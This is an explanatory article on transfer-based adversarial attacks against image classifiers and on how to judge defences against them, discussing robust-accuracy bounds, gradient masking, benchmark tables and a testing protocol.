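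The comparison with Ghost is probably unfair. Ghost makes variants of a surrogate by randomly dropping units and disturbing its skip connections. Its images fool ResNet-50 on 99.3% of attempts but Inception-v3 on only 51.6%. That is very low for a network that is supposedly one of the surrogates, so the attack may have used ResNet-50 alone.

Adding convolutional surrogates gives only a limited gain against transformers. MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 alone fooled ViT on 14.5% of images in the same benchmark, so the plain ensemble more than doubles the rate for about four times the gradient computations. But random resizing reaches 27.5% with one surrogate and no extra gradients, and block shuffle and rotation reaches 54.3%. Combining an ensemble with an input transformation can work better than the transformation alone. In Wang, Mo and colleagues' tests, moving from ResNet-50 to their three-model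 ensemble raised SIA's success on ConViT-B from 6.63% to 22.37%.

### Slightly robust surrogates

The attacker can also change the surrogate by training it adversarially with a perturbation budget much smaller than the attack's. Such a network should rely less on patterns that tiny changes can destroy, so its gradient may point towards features that other networks also use. Wang, Mo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this slight robustness improves transfer by more than 10%.

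The amount and kind of training a surrogate receives affect how well its perturbations transfer. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, single-step perturbations made on the ordinary adversarially trained Inception-v3 caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception-v4, while those made on an undefended Inception-v3 caused 39.2%. The adversarially trained model had learned to produce misleading gradients, which made it a worse source of perturbations.

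RFA, one of the attacks in the extended SGM paper, uses a slightly robust surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled ConViT-B on 36.82% of images, compared with 2.78% for PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 6.63% for SIA. Adding SGM with $\gamma = 0.6$ raised this rate to 51.37%. SGM also raised RFA's success rate on convolutional targets, for example from 75.16% to 83.47% on SENet-154.

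With SGM added to both, attacks from this single slightly robust ResNet-50 fooled ConViT-B more often than RFA on the three-model ensemble, which reached 46.79%. The ensemble did better against SENet-154, at 86.78%, and the two runs used different values of $\gamma$, so the comparison doesn't show that extra surrogates are harmful. The choice of surrogate network also matters a good deal. RFA on Inception-v3 fooled ConViT-B on only 3.89% of images, or 6.83% with SGM.

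## What a transfer attack can show about a defence

In Wu and colleagues' tests, success rates against one defended network, Inc-v3-ens3, ranged from 12.47% to 87.65%, depending on the attack and its surrogates. A researcher who had run only the weakest attack might have concluded that the network classifies almost nine in ten attacked images correctly. The strongest attack shows that the true figure is at most about one in eight, so although both measurements are sound, the higher success rate is much more informative about the network.

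### An upper limit on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack within the budget. For a model $f$ and $n$ test images,

$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|x' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right].$$

An image counts towards $R$ only if the model gives the right label for every altered version that the budget allows. An attack tries one of these versions. If the model gets it wrong, the image is lost. If the model gets it right, some other version might still fool it. With a success rate $s$ counted over all $n$ images, this gives

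$$R \le 1 - s.$$

No attack gives a limit in the other direction, however often it fails.

Several attacks together can give a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy than the best of them alone. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools images 3 to 6. Each has a success rate of 40%, so either alone would limit robust accuracy to 60%. Together they fool six images, which lowers the limit to 40%. To combine attacks this way, a researcher has to record which images each attack fooled, not just how many.

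The limit holds only if the images are within the budget when the target receives them. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store, and they recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing. PNG is safer because JPG compression alters the pixels again and can push some past the budget.

A lower limit takes a mathematical proof. Randomized smoothing, one of the defences in the 2026 benchmark, comes with one. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a noisy copy gets the right label with probability $q > 1/2$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

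$$\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $q = 0.99$, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the guarantee reaches a length of 1.16. But an attack that changes all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image by 16/255 has a length of 24.3. The guarantee is real, yet it doesn't cover the attacks in this literature. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also warns against assuming that certified defences withstand attacks designed for them, and cites one, the Shadow Attack, that defeats such defences.

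### When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack

An attacker with white-box access can do everything a transfer attacker can, including using the same adversarial image. So the best white-box attack is at least as successful as the best transfer attack on the same images and with the same budget. If a transfer attack succeeds more often in an experiment, the white-box attack tested was not the best one available.

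The ordinary adversarially trained Inception-v3 described earlier was such a case, because a single step along its own gradient fooled it less often than a single step along another network's gradient.

A gradient-based attack can fail because it uses too few steps or a poor step size, or because it has a bug. It can also fail because of gradient masking, in which adversarial images still exist close to the original but the model's gradient doesn't lead to them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, and lists three kinds.

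A defence has **shattered gradients** when it includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The sign of zero is zero, so I-FGSM returns the original image after any number of steps. The defence's measured error rate under this attack is then the same as its error rate on unaltered images.

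An image made on an undefended surrogate doesn't depend on gradients through the defence's rounding step, which are zero almost everywhere. The rounding can even enlarge the attack's changes. If it takes each pixel to the nearest multiple of 32, a pixel of value 100 normally becomes 96, but if the attack raises it to 116, it becomes 128, so rounding doubles the change from 16 to 32. A white-box attacker who knows about the rounding can also get past it by applying it in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass.

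A defence has **stochastic gradients** when it changes the image or the network at random, so each gradient applies to only one random draw. Random resizing and padding, described earlier, is an example, and an attacker can defeat it by averaging gradients over many draws.

**Exploding and vanishing gradients.** The defence runs a network repeatedly, each time on its own previous output. The backward pass then multiplies a long chain of derivatives. If each of 50 repetitions shrinks the gradient tenfold, the result is about $10^{-50}$ of its original size, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. (Milder shrinking does less harm to these attacks, because they use only the sign.)

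*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack technique for each kind of obfuscated gradient. The attacks circumvented seven of the nine defences in its case study, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference.

A transfer attack is an easy way to check for gradient masking because it never uses the defended model's gradient. If it does better than a white-box attack, that is evidence of masking. If the white-box attack does better, the gradients may still be masked, because the transfer attack may have failed for another reason, such as a surrogate unlike the target.

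Comparing the attacks image by image can also reveal failures of the white-box attack, even when it has the higher overall success rate. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 60% of test images and a transfer attack succeeds on 30%, but a sixth of the transfer attack's successes are on images that the white-box attack missed. The white-box attack then failed to find adversarial images that exist for 5% of the test set, and robust accuracy is at most 35%.

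### Attacks designed for the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker works out how a particular defence operates and then chooses the loss, the gradient and the transformations to beat it. The tools are much the same as in other attacks.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that few defences had withstood adaptive attacks and that other researchers quickly showed most proposals to be incorrect. It attributes much of this to the difficulty of running a proper security evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences. Unlike many earlier designers, the designers of these defences had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, but their tests were incomplete.

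No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This suggests that running a standard set of attacks isn't enough to certify a defence. That applies especially to transfer attacks, because the attacker builds the same images whatever the defence is.

Papers on transfer attacks usually use defences to test attacks, rather than the other way round. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe success against defended models as a more reliable gauge of an attack's strength. This is reasonable for ranking attacks, since a defence that blocks weak attacks helps to separate them from strong ones. But the resulting tables tend to leave out what a defender needs most, which is the result of a white-box attack on the same defence. Neither the 2026 benchmark nor the defence results in the extended SGM paper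 by Wang, Mo and colleagues include one alongside the transfer attacks.

### The 2017 competition defences

The test of DI2-FGSM on entries from the NIPS 2017 competition shows how a transfer attack can become partly adaptive. Xie and colleagues split 5,000 images into 50 batches and randomly chose a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each, as the competition had done.

Leaving out the three targets that were also surrogates, the attack faced the competition's three best defences:

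- TsAIL, in first place, runs the image through a denoising network before classifying it.
- The entry by "iyswim" randomly resizes and pads the image.
- Anil Thomas's entry, in third place, applies JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

The table gives the success rates against these three, their mean (calculated from the individual figures) and the published average over all six targets.

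| Attack | TsAIL | iyswim | Anil Thomas | Mean of three defences | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 62.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 35.7% | 66.4% |
| DI2-FGSM | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 68.1% |
| M-DI2-FGSM | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 51.4% | 73.0% |

The published average greatly overstates how successful the attacks were, but it also understates the benefit of random resizing by more than half. M-DI2-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by 6.6 points in the published average and by 15.7 points on the three real defences. The average difference is smaller because random resizing slightly lowers success on the three targets that were also surrogates, where there was little left to gain.

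The random budgets add some noise. MI-FGSM averaged 66.4% when Xie and colleagues ran it and 64.2% in the official competition results, and they attribute the difference to the random draw of budgets. This 2.2-point difference is a third of the published 6.6-point lead, but small compared with the 15.7 points.

Random resizing and padding helped the attack most, by 24.1 points, against the defence that also resizes and pads at random. The attacker had in effect practised on that defence. The gain was 17.8 points against Anil Thomas's mixture of transformations and 5.1 against the denoiser, which works quite differently.

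Even so, this was a weak adaptive attack, because it drew at most one random pattern per step and was spread over eight surrogates. It left the random-resizing defence with 30.2% accuracy, whereas expectation over transformation reduced a defence of the same kind to 0%. The set-ups differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a reader who took 30.2% as the defence's robustness would have greatly overestimated it.

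TsAIL, which uses the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), looks like the real success, with at least 77.3% accuracy against every attack in the table. The 2026 benchmark tests HGD against newer attacks.

### Defences in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested every attack on five defences, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate for most of them and a budget of 16:

- **AT** is a network adversarially trained with a fast method that keeps the cost of making the training perturbations low.
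- **HGD** is the denoiser. Its training compares the classifier's output for the cleaned image with its output for the original, so that small leftover errors don't grow as they pass through the classifier.
- **RS** is randomized smoothing.
- **NRP**, the neural representation purifier, is a network trained without labels to remove perturbations before classification.
- **DiffPure** adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise, to clean away the noise and the perturbation together.

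The table gives the share of images that each defended model misclassified. DRA is a model-related attack that fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. The last row gives the lowest rate any untargeted attack in the benchmark reached against each defence.

| Attack | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
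| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| TIM | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| DIM | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| SGM | 41.3% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 64.3% | 15.0% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| Lowest in the benchmark | 38.4% | 1.4% | 26.2% | 15.3% | 8.4% |

Of the five defences, HGD has the lowest error rate under I-FGSM and the highest under OPS. This denoiser withstood a large surrogate ensemble in the 2017 test, but it classified only 1.9% of images correctly when the attacker used OPS on a single ResNet-50. The 2017 test used smaller budgets on average, which helped the defence, but MI-FGSM and OPS had the same budget in 2026, and their success rates against HGD still differed by 80 percentage points.

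The OPS results show that DiffPure's robust accuracy is at most 11.1% on these images. Testing with only DIM or SGM would be misleading here too, because DiffPure is the best defence in the table against either attack. OPS computes far more gradients than the other attacks, but a defender can't assume that attackers lack computing time.

Under the strongest attack in the benchmark against each defence, robust accuracy is at most 29.2% for AT, 14.3% for RS, 11.1% for DiffPure, 4.0% for NRP and 1.9% for HGD. These figures rank only the upper limits on robust accuracy, with adversarial training first. An adaptive attack on any of the five defences could lower its limit and change the order.

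The attacks also rank differently against defences than against undefended networks. TIM does worse than MI-FGSM on the undefended targets, but on DiffPure it causes more than twice the error rate that MI-FGSM does. TIM also beats DIM against DiffPure and randomized smoothing, but does clearly worse than DIM against HGD.

### How many of the errors does the attack cause?

The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, including those that the defended model would have misclassified without the attack. It doesn't report the defences' error rates on unaltered images, which makes it much harder to tell whether an attack had any effect. The results can still set an upper limit on robust accuracy, because robust accuracy also counts errors on the original images.

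An attack seldom corrects more errors than it causes, so a defence's error rate on unaltered images is probably no higher than the lowest rate under attack in its column. By this reasoning, AT misclassifies at most about 38.4% of unaltered images, which means that OPS raised AT's error rate by at least 22.5 points, DIM by at least 3.0 and I-FGSM by at least 1.3. The same calculation gives increases under OPS of at least 43.2 points for RS, 77.2 for NRP, 80.5 for DiffPure and 96.7 for HGD.

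These are minimum effects, and the true ones could be much larger. If $e$ is the error rate on unaltered images and the attack corrects none of those errors, the success rate on images that the model first got right is

$$\frac{s - e}{1 - e}.$$

For I-FGSM against AT, with $s = 39.7\%$, this is 2.1% if $e$ is 38.4% but 13.9% if $e$ is 30%. Without a row for unaltered images, the table doesn't show whether the published 39.7% comes from an attack that almost never works or from one that works on about one image in seven.

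The defence tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues have the same problem. Plain PGD scored 63.15% against their version of randomized smoothing, while the closely related I-FGSM scored 26.2% in the benchmark. Against a network adversarially trained with the same fast method, PGD scored lower in their tests (21.25%) than I-FGSM did in the benchmark (39.7%). Differences in noise level, trained weights or test images could each produce such gaps.

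In these tests, ten attacks of very different strength all have success rates between 59.60% and 68.01% against randomized smoothing, so most of the model's errors probably have little to do with the attacks.

Adding SGM raised the success rate of all five attacks tested against all six defences. The gain was largest against HGD, where PGD's success rate rose from 11.78% to 29.53%. Against the three adversarially trained networks, the gain was between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points. Two different attacks have identical results against one of these networks, including the standard deviations, so that row needs checking.

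Targeted attacks avoid most of the problem, since a model that misclassifies an unaltered image will rarely choose the attacker's class. In the benchmark's targeted tests of input transformations, eight of the nine attacks succeeded on at most 0.2% of images against AT and at most 0.1% against RS. Causing a particular error is much harder than causing any error, so these low rates don't show that the attacks are harmless.

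The ninth is OPS, with 45.2% against AT and 70.0% against HGD. I doubt a rerun would reproduce these figures, since the same attack reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. They look more like untargeted error rates entered in the wrong table.

### Defences built against transfer attacks

Some defences aim only to stop attackers who don't have the model's weights. Ensemble adversarial training was an early example. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual white-box assumption is unrealistic, because a strong white-box attack takes expertise in both machine learning and the system under attack. They propose defending instead against transfer attacks from publicly available models, and design their defence by modelling the attacker and defender as players in a game.

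"Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models" tested the PubDef defence with 24 public models and 11 attacks on three image datasets. On ImageNet, PubDef kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and it lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images.

That is a large advantage if the attacker has no other options. But 62% is an upper limit even against transfer attacks alone, because a better surrogate or a newer attack could do more damage than any of the 264 possible pairings of 24 models and 11 attacks. HGD also looked strong against the transfer attacks of its time. The comparison with adversarial training is a little unfair, because adversarial training aims to protect a model whose weights the attacker has.

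It is reasonable to assume that attackers are limited to transfer attacks when three conditions hold. The weights must stay secret, which rules out downloadable models and makes models inside phones or cameras doubtful. The defended model shouldn't be a lightly adjusted copy of a public one, because the attacker could then use the public model to mount a nearly white-box attack. And attackers must not be able to query the model freely, since they could then use query-based attacks. A public service that labels any picture sent to it fails this last condition unless it limits and monitors requests.

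The number of attempts matters even without useful feedback. Suppose an attacker submits five different pictures, each with a 38% chance of getting through, and needs only one to succeed. If the chances were independent, the attacker would have a 91% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because the same defence may block all five for the same reason, but an average accuracy of 62% still gives little assurance to a defender who has to stop every attempt.

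### A protocol for testing a defence

A useful test of a defence has to run the transfer attack in a setup where it could plausibly succeed, tune it without using the target model, and include an attack that doesn't rely on transfer.

1. **Fix the threat model first.** State the budget, whether the attacker has the weights, and how many queries they can make. Use the budget that the defence was built for, and report larger ones separately.
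2. **Measure the error on unaltered images.** Run them through the complete defence, including any denoising or random resizing. Report attack success both over all images and over those that the defence first classified correctly.
3. **Choose varied surrogates.** Include convolutional networks and vision transformers, attacked singly and together. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, because stronger data augmentation has made those networks more robust. If a surrogate shares the target's network or training method, say so and report the results without it as well.
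4. **Tune the attack on other models.** Hold out one of the attacker's own models, and choose $p$, $\gamma$ and the number of steps by the success rate on it. This works well for $\gamma$. When Wang, Mo and colleagues tuned it for ResNet-50 by attacking ResNet-152, they arrived at 0.2, which also worked well against DenseNet-201. For $p$, include 1 among the values.
5. **Match the computation.** Give each attack the same number of gradients per image, then repeat the comparison with a larger number. A defence that holds only against cheap attacks may just be expensive to break.
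6. **Test several kinds of attack.** At a minimum, use momentum alone, random resizing, a blurred gradient, SGM, and one of the strongest recent transformations. Save the images as PNG files, and repeat the classification several times if the defence is random.
7. **Run white-box attacks on the complete defence.** Start with PGD, using enough steps for the loss to stop rising. Then design an adaptive attack that averages over any randomness and replaces steps that have no useful derivative.
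8. **Check that the white-box attack works.** Its success rate should not fall below that of any transfer attack. It should also approach 100% as the budget grows. With a budget of 128, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than giving one label to everything.
9. **Combine the results image by image.** Count an image as lost if any attack within the budget fooled the defence, or if the defence misclassified the original.

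Suppose a defence gives the following error rates at a budget of 16. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 8% |
| PGD on the defence itself | 20% |
| Strongest transfer attack | 35% |
| Adaptive white-box attack | 70% |
| Any of the above | 74% |

PGD does worse than the transfer attack, and masked gradients are a likely reason. Its 20% result therefore doesn't show how strong the defence is. The transfer attack raises the error rate by 27 points. If the weights are secret and attackers can't query the model, the defender can expect at most 65% accuracy against a well-prepared attacker, and less once somebody finds a better surrogate. If the weights might leak, the defender can expect at most 26%.
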